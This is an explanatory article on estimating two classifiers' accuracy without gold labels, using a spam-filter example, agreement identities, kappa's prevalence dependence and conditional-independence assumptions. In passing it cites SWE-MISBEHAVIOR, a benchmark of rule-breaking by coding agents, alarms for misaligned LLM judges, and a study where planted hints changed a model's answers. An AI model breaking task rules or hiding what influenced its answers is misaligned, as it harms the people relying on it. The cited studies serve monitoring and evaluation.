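# Estimating classifier accuracy without gold labels from two imperfect proxies and their agreement rate

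## The task and the numbers it starts from

Estimating a classifier's accuracy without gold labels means working out how often it is right without having the correct answers to check against. Two classifiers provide a little more information than one because, although both make mistakes, an observer can count how often their yes-or-no labels agree on the same items.

A mail provider runs two spam filters over the same 1,000 messages. Filter A flags 340 of them, filter B flags 380, and the two give the same verdict on 740. Nobody has read the messages. The provider wants to know how accurate each filter is, which one is better, and how many of the messages are spam. The same problem arises when two radiologists read the same chest films or two language models grade the same answers. A *proxy* is a classifier, test or rater whose label stands in for the truth and is sometimes wrong. An item's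 *gold label*, Y, is its true label, here spam or not spam.

Medical researchers studied the problem first. Yerushalmy, in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (1947), discussed how to judge a diagnostic method, with special reference to X-rays. Buck and Gart (1966), in *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies*, related indices of agreement to how common a disease is, and their companion paper (Gart and Buck, 1966) gave a probabilistic model for comparing tests. In 1979 Dawid and Skene modelled panels of raters, using five anaesthetists' assessments of the same patients' fitness for surgery. By 1988 there were enough scattered methods that Walter and Irwig wrote a unifying review, *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. Machine-learning researchers later adopted the rater models. For example,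 *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) fits Dawid and Skene's model to four language-model systems that search company filings for debt covenants.

### Prevalence, positive rates and error rates

The *prevalence* π is the share of items that are truly positive. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 messages are spam, so π = 0.3, though the provider can't know this. A proxy's *sensitivity* s is the probability that it labels a truly positive item positive. Its *false positive rate* f is the probability that it labels a truly negative item positive. (Medical writers usually quote *specificity*, which is 1 − f.) Filter A has s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so it catches 270 of the 300 spam messages and wrongly flags 70 of the 700 good ones. Filter B has s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, so it catches 240 and wrongly flags 140.

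*Accuracy* is the share of all items that a proxy labels correctly, and the error rate e is the remainder. Prevalence sets the weights:

accuracy = πs + (1 − π)(1 − f)

Filter A's accuracy is 0.9 and filter B's is 0.8. Each filter's accuracy equals its sensitivity only because its error rate is the same on spam and on good mail.

A useless classifier can have high accuracy. A filter that never flagged anything would classify 70% of these messages correctly. *Youden's J*, defined as s − f, is 0 for such a filter and 1 for a perfect one; here J is 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. Accuracy and J can also rank two classifiers differently. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two automatic judges on 1,000 labelled examples, of which 8.3% were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and had a specificity of 0.85, while the other caught 57% and had a specificity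 of 0.92. The less sensitive judge had higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), because most examples were not violations, but a lower J (0.49 against 0.61).

People use the phrase "base rate" for two quantities that need separate names. One is the prevalence. The other is a proxy's *positive rate*, the share of items it labels positive, with the symbol p_A or p_B. The provider can count positive rates directly. They depend on prevalence through

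p_A = πs_A + (1 − π)f_A

and likewise for B, which gives 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34 for filter A and 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38 for filter B. Neither is 0.3. A positive rate matches the prevalence only when false alarms and misses happen to be equal in number, and with a rare class the mismatch can be enormous: if 1% of the mail were spam, filter A would still flag 10.8% of it. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), called the frequency of positive tests a bad estimate of prevalence for this sort of reason. According to Walter and Irwig, false positives usually do more of the damage than missed cases.

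The formula rearranges to p_A = f_A + J_A π, a straight line in π whose slope is Youden's J. When the share of spam rises by ten percentage points, filter A's flag rate rises by eight points and filter B's by six.

### Recovering the two-by-two table

The two labels sort every message into one of four cells. As shares of all messages, they are:

| | B positive | B negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
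| **A positive** | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| **A negative** | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| **Total** | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The *agreement rate* a is the share of items on which the labels match, 0.23 + 0.51 = 0.74, and the disagreement rate d is 1 − a = 0.26. Published studies often give only p_A, p_B and a, but that is enough to rebuild the table. Let x be the share that both proxies label positive. The share that both label negative is then 1 − p_A − p_B + x, where adding x back corrects for having subtracted the doubly flagged items twice. The two matching cells sum to a, so a = 1 − p_A − p_B + 2x, and therefore

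P(both positive) = (a + p_A + p_B − 1) / 2

In the example this is (0.74 + 0.34 + 0.38 − 1) / 2 = 0.23, and subtraction fills in the other cells. The table also determines p_A, p_B and a, so the two descriptions carry the same information. Since no cell can be negative, a must lie between |p_A + p_B − 1| and 1 − |p_A − p_B|. Reported figures outside that range contain an error or come from different sets of items.

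The table also gives the *covariance* of the proxies, c = P(both positive) − p_A p_B. Two independent filters with these positive rates would jointly flag 0.34 × 0.38 = 0.1292 of the messages. These filters jointly flag 0.23, so c = 0.1008.

The recovery also works on real data. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied several automatic classifiers to 10,276 reasoning traces, the written-out working that a language model produces before its answer. A planted hint had changed the model's answer in every case, and the classifiers had to decide whether the trace acknowledged the hint. A pipeline of text patterns and language-model judges labelled 82.6% of the traces positive, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 69.7% positive, and the two agreed on 73.1%. The formula gives 62.7% as the share that both labelled positive. Young's cell counts add up to 6,439 such traces,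 which is also 62.7%.

In this case, though, the pipeline's patterns looked for a mention of the hint, while the Sonnet judge had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer. On hints that invited the model to defer to someone's opinion, the pipeline alone gave a positive label 883 times and Sonnet alone only twice. This looks more like a difference in definitions than random error. An estimate of accuracy assumes a single gold label that both proxies are meant to match, and the definition of that label can't be calculated from the table.

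### Three observed numbers, five unknowns

The five unknowns are π, s_A, f_A, s_B and f_B. The table's four cells must sum to 1, so it supplies only three free numbers. Walter and Irwig give the general count for R raters in one population as 2R + 1 unknowns and 2^R − 1 free observed numbers. Two raters therefore leave five unknowns and three observed numbers, so at least two additional constraints are needed. More messages would make the three observed shares more precise but would not supply those constraints. Adding a second population with a different prevalence (the Hui–Walter method) or a third rater can make the counts match, under further assumptions.

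The count of five unknowns assumes *conditional independence*, which means that among items of the same true class, one proxy's label gives no information about the other's. The example has this property by construction. The share of spam that both filters flag is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and the share of good mail is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so both flag 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.23 of all messages. If the filters tended to misclassify the same messages, the spam and the good mail would each need one more number to describe that tendency, and there would be seven unknowns.

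The shortfall is easy to see in the example. Each of these three settings satisfies conditional independence and reproduces the provider's table (the entries are rounded to two decimals):

| Setting | π | s_A | f_A | s_B | f_B | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual one | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A is perfect | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
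| B is perfect | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

### Treating one proxy as the truth

Scoring one proxy against the other as if the other were the gold standard assumes that the other has an s of 1 and an f of 0. If the provider treats filter B as the standard, A's apparent sensitivity is 0.61, because A flags 230 of the 380 messages that B flags. A's true sensitivity is 0.9. Its apparent accuracy is 0.74, when its true accuracy is also 0.9. If the provider treats A as the standard instead, B's apparent accuracy is 0.74, against a true 0.8. Apparent accuracy is the same in both cases because it is the agreement rate, so it cannot show which filter is better. In this example, it understates the accuracy of A, the better filter, by 0.16 and that of B by 0.06.

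Medical tests have been misjudged in this way. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) gives a hypothetical case with 200 subjects, half of them diseased. The accepted standard never raises a false alarm but misses 20 of the 100 diseased. A new test with a sensitivity of 95% and no false alarms finds 19 of those 20. Because the standard labels them healthy, they count as false alarms, and the new test's measured specificity drops from 100% to 84%. The paper also gives a real case, for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. An antibody test called ELISA had a specificity of only 73.1% when measured against bacterial culture, and researchers had discarded it. When Lim and colleagues modelled culture as fallible, they estimated that it caught only about 62% of cases and that ELISA's specificity was about 95%. These estimates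 depend on the model's assumptions, including that culture gives no false positives.

Walter and Irwig state that, in general, a test's error rates come out too high if the standard is fallible and its errors are unrelated to the test's. Shared errors bias the rates downward. For example, two filters trained on the same mislabelled messages could agree almost everywhere and both look nearly perfect. Human labels can also be a fallible standard. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that scoring a language-model judge against an imperfect human annotator measures the judge's agreement with that annotator.

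In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration asks test makers not to use "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a fallible standard. It asks them to instead report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", along with the two-by-two table. The agency's reason is that two tests "could agree and both be wrong".

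### Why Cohen's kappa does not measure accuracy

Where no gold standard exists, medical researchers commonly fall back on Cohen's kappa as evidence of validity, according to *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* (2009). Jacob Cohen introduced the statistic in 1960 to discount the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (a − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

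For the two filters, p_e is 0.5384 and κ = 0.2016 / 0.4616 = 0.44, which is "moderate" on the usual verbal scale. The numerator is exactly 2c, so kappa is a rescaling of the covariance and adds no information beyond p_A, p_B and a. It is 0.44 in all three settings of the earlier table, including those in which one filter never errs.

It also moves with prevalence while the proxies stay the same. If the sensitivities and false positive rates of the two filters are held fixed and only the amount of spam changes, the figures are:

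| π | p_A | p_B | a | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.206 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.140 | 0.230 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.340 | 0.380 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

When spam is rare, both filters label most messages negative, so chance agreement p_e approaches a and kappa's numerator, a − p_e, becomes small. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, did the same calculation for two raters who are each right 90% of the time in both classes. They agree on 82% of items at any prevalence, but kappa rises from 0.07 at 1% prevalence to 0.64 at 50%. Raw agreement is constant here only because the error rates are equal in the two classes. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, Gwet's agreement rate falls from 0.82 to 0.68 as prevalence goes from 0 to 1.

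The effect is easy to find in practice. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026), two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. With 52 shared yeses and one shared no, kappa was 0.18. When the matches were instead split 27 and 26, agreement was still 88% but kappa rose to 0.77. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, compares an AI judge with human annotators and reports a kappa of 0.85 for one type of violation and −0.01 for another. It attributes such negative scores largely to the rarity of the violations. Treating the −0.01 as a measure of the judge's quality could be badly misleading, but with so few positives there is also little evidence that the judge is good.

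Switching to another coefficient, such as Gwet's AC1, does not solve this problem. AC1 uses a different chance term but also varies with prevalence. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, changing which documents were counted moved prevalence towards one half. Kappa then rose for all six pairs of systems, while AC1 fell for all six. Both coefficients depend only on p_A, p_B and a, so neither can be used to distinguish between settings that share those three numbers.

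## What agreement shows before any assumption is made

The two filters agreed on 740 messages. Both were right on some of these and both were wrong on the rest. With only two possible labels, two wrong labels always match, so the provider cannot tell from the verdicts which agreements are correct. An item that both proxies label wrongly is a *shared error*, and e_AB is the share of all items that are shared errors.

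### The agreement identity

Adding the two error rates counts every shared error twice. At least one proxy is therefore wrong on e_A + e_B − e_AB of the items, and both are right on the remaining 1 − e_A − e_B + e_AB. The agreement rate is that remainder plus the shared errors:

a = 1 − e_A − e_B + 2e_AB

In the example, filter A mislabels 100 messages, filter B mislabels 200, and 20 messages fall in both groups. The agreement rate is therefore 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.74, the rate the provider observed.

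Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derived this identity and extended it to larger groups of classifiers in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014). For N classifiers, they count 2^N − N − 1 agreement equations and 2^N − 1 unknown individual and joint error rates, so two classifiers give one equation in three unknowns.

In terms of the disagreement rate d, the identity becomes

(e_A + e_B) / 2 = d/2 + e_AB

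The mean error of the two filters is half their disagreement rate plus the rate at which both are wrong, here 0.13 + 0.02 = 0.15. The provider can measure only the disagreement rate. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) uses the same equation, averaged over random pairs from a large collection of classifiers, to bound the error of their combined vote. The bound is four times the mean error minus twice the mean disagreement. Unlabelled items are enough to estimate the mean disagreement but not the mean error.

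### Limits on the error rates

The rate of shared errors can't be negative, so the mean error is at least d/2, or 0.13 for the two filters. The rate of shared errors also can't exceed the agreement rate a, so the mean error is at most d/2 + a = 1 − d/2, or 0.87. The two error rates can differ by at most d, or 0.26. Shared errors add equally to both rates, so any gap must come from the 260 disputed messages, on each of which exactly one filter is wrong. The gap would reach 0.26 if the same filter were wrong on all of them. The true gap is 0.10, because A is wrong on 80 of the disputed messages and B on 180.

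Every pair of error rates within these limits is possible, because the filters' verdicts are consistent with any set of messages being the spam. For the same reason, the positive rates p_A and p_B constrain accuracy only once something is known about how many messages are spam.

Higher agreement widens the limits on the mean error. At 74% agreement, the mean error lies between 0.13 and 0.87. At 100% agreement, both filters must have the same error rate, but that rate can be anything from 0 to 1. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) develops a logic of evaluation without labels that starts from this asymmetry. Two experts who disagree cannot both be perfect, but complete agreement excludes no possible score. Platanios and colleagues note that replacing every error rate e with 1 − e leaves all the agreement rates unchanged,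 so two filters with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 can produce the same agreement as two with accuracies of 0.1 and 0.2. Requiring each filter to be right more than half the time would rule out the second pair, but would only lower the upper limit on the mean error to 0.5.

The lower limit is still useful. Suppose the provider requires both filters to be at least 90% accurate. Two such filters could disagree on at most 20% of messages, but these disagree on 26%, so at least one fails the requirement. It is B, but we can't tell that from the counts. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this principle to build alarms for groups of language models that grade other models' work. The alarms have no false positives, because one goes off only when no possible answer key would make all the graders meet the standard.

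They do assume that a correct answer key exists. In MT-Bench, a set of human judgments about which of two chatbot answers is better, the experts agree with each other about 80% of the time. If every comparison has one correct answer, two experts who agree at that rate must have an average error rate of at least 10%, because at least one is wrong whenever they disagree. This limit also holds with more than two labels. The alternative is that some comparisons have no correct answer. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes that researchers who build answer keys from disagreeing experts report what the disagreement implies about the experts' competence. This seems sensible, because "80% agreement" sounds more reassuring than it should.

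The structure of some tasks reveals part of e_AB without any labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) pairs each claim with its complement, such as "61 is less than 72" with "61 is more than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true. A classifier that accepts both is wrong about the false one, so two classifiers that each accept both must have made the same mistake. In the paper's example, two classifiers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so six shared errors can be confirmed without labels.

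The check does not detect the other four. If both classifiers accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, and an observer would see the same answers if the other claim were true. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no larger lower bound can be derived from the verdicts without an assumption about which claims are true. The check works worst on classifiers trained to give consistent answers, because they rarely contradict themselves even when they share many errors.

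### What a known prevalence adds

Sometimes the prevalence is available from elsewhere. A health authority may know how common a disease is, and the frequencies of letters in English are easy to compute for a system that reads handwriting. Knowing π turns the comparison of A with the truth into a two-by-two table with known totals, p_A on one side and π on the other. It is the same kind of table as the one for A and B, and the same limits apply to its matching cells:

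|1 − p_A − π| ≤ accuracy of A ≤ 1 − |p_A − π|

With π = 0.3 and p_A = 0.34, the accuracy of A is between 0.36 and 0.96. The upper end is below 1 because filter A flags 340 messages when only 300 are spam, so at least 40 of its flags are wrong. At the lower end, none of the flagged messages is spam, so A is wrong about all 340 and about the 300 spam messages it let through. The same calculation gives B an accuracy between 0.32 and 0.92.

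A narrow range for accuracy is not necessarily informative. At 1% spam, where filter A flags 10.8% of the mail, its accuracy must lie between 0.882 and 0.902. This range is narrow because there is too little spam for misses to affect accuracy much, and the filter's sensitivity could still be anything from 0 to 1.

B's labels do not narrow the range of possible accuracies for A taken alone. Each accuracy in that range can arise from some number of spam messages among those A flagged and some number among those it did not. B's labels divide both groups, but nothing yet requires B to be right about any particular message, so the spam can fall anywhere within each group. Every accuracy in A's range is therefore compatible with some accuracy for B.

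The choice does affect which accuracies remain possible for B. With the prevalence at 0.3 and the table from the example, the combinations include:

| If the accuracy of A is | the accuracy of B lies between |
|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.32 and 0.62 |
| 0.66 | 0.40 and 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 and 0.84 |
| 0.96 | 0.70 and 0.78 |

The filters cannot both reach the top of their separate accuracy ranges. For A to have an accuracy of 0.96, all 300 spam messages must be among the 340 it flagged. B flagged only 230 of those 340, so it missed at least 70 spam messages, and it also flagged 150 good messages that A did not. B is wrong at least 220 times. Knowing the prevalence also lowers the upper bound on the mean error from 0.87 to 0.66, but leaves the lower bound at 0.13.

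### When agreement equals accuracy

Several researchers have proposed reading accuracy directly from agreement. Subtracting B's accuracy, 1 − e_B, from both sides of the identity shows when this works:

a − (accuracy of B) = 2e_AB − e_A

Agreement equals B's accuracy exactly when B shares half of A's errors. If only A is wrong on an item, the item counts toward B's accuracy but not toward agreement. If both are wrong, it counts toward agreement but not toward B's accuracy. The two rates are therefore equal when these two kinds of item are equally common. Filter B shares only 20 of A's 100 errors, so agreement understates B's accuracy by 0.06.

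A 2025 preprint, *Classification Accuracy Estimation Without Labels via Architecture-Agnostic Model Agreement*, reports that agreement between two different models "reliably approximates the performance of the weaker model". Its estimator combines the agreement rate with a comparison of the models' output probabilities and corrects for class imbalance and calibration bias. On standard image and text benchmarks, the estimates were often within 1–2% of the weaker model's true accuracy.

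Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Since e_AB lies between 0 and e_A, agreement is always within e_A of B's accuracy and, by the same argument, within e_B of A's accuracy. If A is the stronger model, e_A is the smaller margin, so the bound is tighter for the weaker model's accuracy. When the stronger model errs on 2% of the items, raw agreement must be within two percentage points of the weaker model's accuracy, for any number of classes. If the stronger model errs on 20% and the weaker on 25%, the bound only places agreement between 0.55 and 0.95. A close match then requires the right amount of overlap between their errors, and success on benchmarks does not establish that a new pair of models will have it.

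In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) compare a deployed model with a second "check" model and count each disagreement as a mistake by the deployed one. This gives the right accuracy if the check model agrees wherever the deployed model is correct and disagrees wherever it is wrong. They found that the first condition is usually close to true, since both models learn from the same training data. The second condition often fails because the check model makes similar mistakes, and the accuracy estimate is then too high.

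Their remedy is to make the checkers disagree more. They train a group of models and mark as probable mistakes the items on which the group tends to disagree with the deployed model. They then give those items labels different from the deployed model's and train a new group on them. After several rounds, the share of unmarked items is the estimated accuracy. They tested the method on 59 tasks. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, one version cut the estimation error by at least 70% compared with existing methods. The method can't be used on two fixed columns of labels, because it needs the original training data to train new models. It also depends on the new models being right, or at least varied in their answers, where the deployed model is wrong.

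### Co-validation: two runs of one learning algorithm

A different way to learn about the overlap is to control how the two classifiers come about. Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, train the same algorithm on two independent training sets and measure how often the resulting classifiers disagree on unlabelled items. Let e_x be the probability that a classifier trained this way mislabels item x. Because the training sets are independent, the probability that both classifiers mislabel x is e_x². The expected rate of shared errors is therefore the average of e_x² over items, and the agreement identity becomes

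d/2 = e − E[e_x²]

where e is the algorithm's expected error rate. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so d/2 ≤ e − e². Solving for e gives

(1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2 ≤ e ≤ (1 + √(1 − 2d)) / 2

For a disagreement rate of 0.26, these limits are 0.154 and 0.846, slightly tighter than 0.13 and 0.87. Madani and colleagues acknowledge that the upper limit is seldom useful, because it is above one half. They use the lower limit as an estimate of error, which assumes that items do not differ much in difficulty.

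If an algorithm always outputs the same label, its two runs never disagree, so the lower limit is zero however often it is wrong. Madani and colleagues guard against this by taking the larger of the disagreement limit and the error on the training set. An algorithm could still pass both tests by memorising its training examples and outputting a constant everywhere else.

They tested the method on eight classification tasks, including sorting newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, with support vector machines as the classifiers. For each training-set size they ran 30 trials, and in each trial they split the training set in half 30 times and averaged the disagreement. When the training examples were a random sample, the estimate was too low, as the theory predicts, and ordinary cross-validation on labelled data did well. The method did better under active learning, where the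 algorithm chooses which examples people label and tends to choose hard ones. Cross-validation on those examples overestimated the error, while disagreement on ordinary unlabelled items was closer to the true error on every dataset. The disagreement-based score was also better for choosing among versions of the classifier in this setting. It beat leave-one-out cross-validation in 18 of 26 experiments, lost in 6 and tied in 2.

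### Disagreement as a direct estimate of error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found a much closer relationship for neural networks. They trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design and settings and compared the pair's disagreement with the error rate of one member. Two networks that each err at rate e can disagree on anything from none of the items to 2e of them. In practice they disagreed at a rate close to e. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal had reported this in 2020 for networks trained on separate data, and Jiang and colleagues showed that it nearly holds even when both networks see the same data and differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of the examples. The averages for one network design, trained on 10,000 images from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, were:

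| What differed between the runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 0.336 | 0.348 |
| Training data only | 0.341 | 0.354 |
| Starting weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Order of the examples only | 0.335 | 0.302 |

For runs on the same data, the disagreement rate was about three percentage points below the error rate. The pattern also held in harder conditions, where networks trained on only 2,000 images, or on a 100-class dataset, had error rates of 50–60%.

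With two classes, d = e would mean that exactly half of each network's errors fall on images the other also misclassifies. With ten classes, both networks can misclassify an image and still disagree, so when d = e that proportion can be anywhere from half to all.

Jiang and colleagues explain the equality by *calibration*. When a network is trained many times, some share of the runs gives an item a particular label. The runs are calibrated if these shares match the true frequencies, so that 70% of the messages that 70% of runs flag as spam really are spam. Two random runs disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of these messages. A single run misses 30% of the spam and wrongly flags 70% of the rest, so its error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 42%. In effect, the true label behaves like the label from one more run. If only half of these messages were spam, the runs would still disagree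 on 42% of them, but the error rate would be 50%.

The theorem concerns averages over many runs of one training procedure. Filters A and B are different products with different error rates, and nothing suggests that their disagreement rate should equal either error rate. If the provider used the disagreement rate to estimate a filter's error rate, it would get 0.26, when the true error rates are 0.10 and 0.20.

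Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the theorem has a circularity even for repeated runs. Checking that the runs are calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, and those labels could be used to measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal also argue that the calibration condition is so strong that the equality follows from it almost immediately. Jiang and colleagues accept the point about labels in the published version of their paper, but they think calibration may be safe to assume when new data resemble the training data.

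Kirsch and Gal then tested whether calibration is stable. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on its test images and on CINIC-10, which mixes in pictures from another source. On both sets, calibration got worse as they included items on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Disagreement is thus less trustworthy where a user would most want to rely on it. Yet the gap between error and disagreement levelled off even as calibration deteriorated, and error kept rising almost linearly with disagreement. The relationship seems to hold better than the theory can explain. Jiang and colleagues' own figures are consistent with this. Their theorem caps the gap at the calibration error, which was 0.044 for the networks in the first row of the table, and the actual gap was 0.012.

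Evidence is mixed when the test data differ from the training data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, the equality held approximately except in three combinations: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. A user without labels could not have identified these exceptions.

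Later work supports the calibration condition for ordinary test data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) proves that the test error of calibrated runs must vary by a predictable amount, and the prediction was accurate across hundreds of tasks. The evidence that the equality extends to every network is weaker. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) notes that the original observations came from models trained until they made no errors on their training data. Models are harder to train to high confidence on complex data such as ImageNet.

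## The two assumptions and how to judge them

Methods that estimate accuracy from the labels of two dissimilar proxies, such as filters A and B, usually assume conditional independence and *positivity*. Conditional independence means that within each true class, neither label gives information about the other. The running example satisfies this by construction. Positivity requires that spam and good mail both occur and that each filter has J above 0.

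### Conditional independence and the covariance

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, describe conditional independence as independence between the classifiers' errors, but their formal definition is more specific. For each true class y and any pair of labels i and j,

P(A = i, B = j | Y = y) = P(A = i | Y = y) × P(B = j | Y = y)

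The definition puts no limit on how often either filter errs.

Over the whole mailbox the two labels are still correlated. A flag from A makes it more likely that a message is spam, and B flags spam more often than good mail. To find the size of the correlation, start with the share of messages that both filters flag:

P(both positive) = πs_A s_B + (1 − π)f_A f_B

Subtracting p_A p_B, with each positive rate written out as πs + (1 − π)f, leaves

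c = π(1 − π)(s_A s_B − s_A f_B − f_A s_B + f_A f_B) = π(1 − π)J_A J_B

For the two filters this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.1008, the covariance the provider can compute from the table. Parisi and colleagues prove the same result for every pair in a group of classifiers. They code the labels as +1 and −1, which makes their covariances four times as large.

Without conditional independence, the formula has two more terms:

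c = π(1 − π)J_A J_B + πc_1 + (1 − π)c_0

Here c_1 is the covariance of the two labels among truly positive items, and c_0 is their covariance among truly negative items. Conditional independence sets both to zero. The provider sees only the total, so positive dependence within a class raises the estimated accuracy and negative dependence lowers it.

### What makes it plausible and what breaks it

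According to Parisi and colleagues, advisers may be nearly independent if they have not communicated, as may algorithms that follow different design principles or use independent sources of information. A filter that reads a message's text and another that checks the sender's history would be a reasonable pair to consider nearly independent. Two filters that read the same text would be a worse choice, particularly if their makers trained them on the same mislabelled messages.

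Some items are also harder than others for any proxy. Suppose that 200 of the 300 spam messages are plain and 100 are disguised. Both filters catch all the plain ones. A catches 70 of the disguised messages and B catches 40, so their sensitivities are still 0.9 and 0.8. If the filters are independent among the disguised messages, they both miss 100 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 messages. Independence over all the spam would give only 300 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 6. The 12 extra shared misses come only from mixing easy and hard messages, and they occur even if neither filter copied the other and the two share no training data.

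In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) list several such causes for automated labelling of texts, including long or difficult texts, overlapping training data and a common prompt. To address them, they assume independence only among items that have the same true class and the same measured features, such as the length, language and style of a text or the version of the prompt. In the example, the provider would apply the assumption separately to plain and disguised messages, and it would hold in both groups. The assumption would still fail if the filters shared an unmeasured source of error.

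This makes the assumption easier to believe, but Egami and Shin's method still needs at least three proxies. With two, each group of similar messages has its own three observed numbers and five unknowns.

Using different evidence does not guarantee independence either. If A reads text, B scans attachments, and each spam message has either suspicious text or a dangerous attachment, then B catches most of the spam that A misses, so c_1 is negative.

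In *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) tried to make classifiers as independent as possible by training them in groups of three and giving each one a separate batch of 200 training items and three features that the others could not use. The accuracy estimates were best on a synthetic dataset whose features had been generated independently, worse on data about mushrooms, and worst on records of people's incomes. One would expect this if the features in the mushroom and income data are related. Education and occupation, for example, tend to go together even among people in the same income class, so a classifier that uses only one of them can make some of the same mistakes as one that uses only the other.

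### Independent errors are a different assumption

"Independent errors" can also mean that the share of items both proxies get wrong is the product of their error rates, e_AB = e_A e_B. This condition applies to all items pooled together, regardless of true class, and is not generally equivalent to conditional independence.

Write e_A1 for A's error rate on truly positive items, which is 1 − s_A, and e_A0 for its error rate on truly negative items, which is f_A. Under conditional independence,

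e_AB = πe_A1 e_B1 + (1 − π)e_A0 e_B0

The algebra that gave the covariance formula now gives

e_AB − e_A e_B = π(1 − π)(e_A1 − e_A0)(e_B1 − e_B0)

The two assumptions therefore coincide only if at least one proxy errs equally often in both classes, or if one class is missing. Filters A and B each err equally often in both classes, so their shared error rate is exactly 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the running example can't be used to tell the assumptions apart.

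If two proxies instead each have s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, and half the items are positive, each proxy errs on 10% of positives and 30% of negatives, or 20% overall. Under conditional independence, both err on 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5% of items, while the product of their error rates is 4%. Three quarters of the first proxy's errors are on negatives, so an error by it makes the item more likely to be negative, which raises the chance that the second proxy also errs from 20% to 25%.

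The gap can be much larger when one class is rare. To measure how far the errors of their noun-phrase classifiers were from independent, Platanios and colleagues averaged the absolute value of e_AB / (e_A e_B) − 1 over pairs and tasks. The average would be 0 for independent errors, and it was 8.18. This is good evidence against independent errors, but we can infer little from it about conditional independence. Suppose that 5% of items are positive and two conditionally independent classifiers each miss half of them and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. Both have an error rate of 3.45%, and they share errors on about 1.26% of items, so the measure is 9.6. Most of the shared errors are missed positives, and the measure would be high for any two classifiers that both missed many positives.

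### Corrada-Emmanuel's objection to the Platanios formula

Platanios and colleagues used independent errors to derive a formula for three classifiers. Putting e_AB = e_A e_B into the agreement identity gives

2a_AB − 1 = (1 − 2e_A)(1 − 2e_B)

where a_AB is the agreement rate of A and B. A third classifier C supplies two more equations of this form. Multiplying the equations for A's two pairs and dividing by the equation for the remaining pair leaves (1 − 2e_A)², so

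e_A = ½ [1 − √((2a_AB − 1)(2a_AC − 1) / (2a_BC − 1))]

The solution takes the positive square root because Platanios and colleagues require every error rate to be below one half.

Corrada-Emmanuel argues that this solution is wrong and logically inconsistent. He first argues that shared errors must be counted separately within each true class, so replacing e_AB with e_A e_B is "algebraically fallacious". He also argues that, because every error rate in a finite test is a ratio of whole numbers, the quantity under the square root would have to be a perfect square for every set of independent classifiers. He considers this too great a coincidence to believe.

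The charge of inconsistency is wrong, because the formula is correct under the assumption that Platanios and colleagues state. If the three pairs satisfy e_AB = e_A e_B exactly, the quantity under the root is always the perfect square (1 − 2e_A)².

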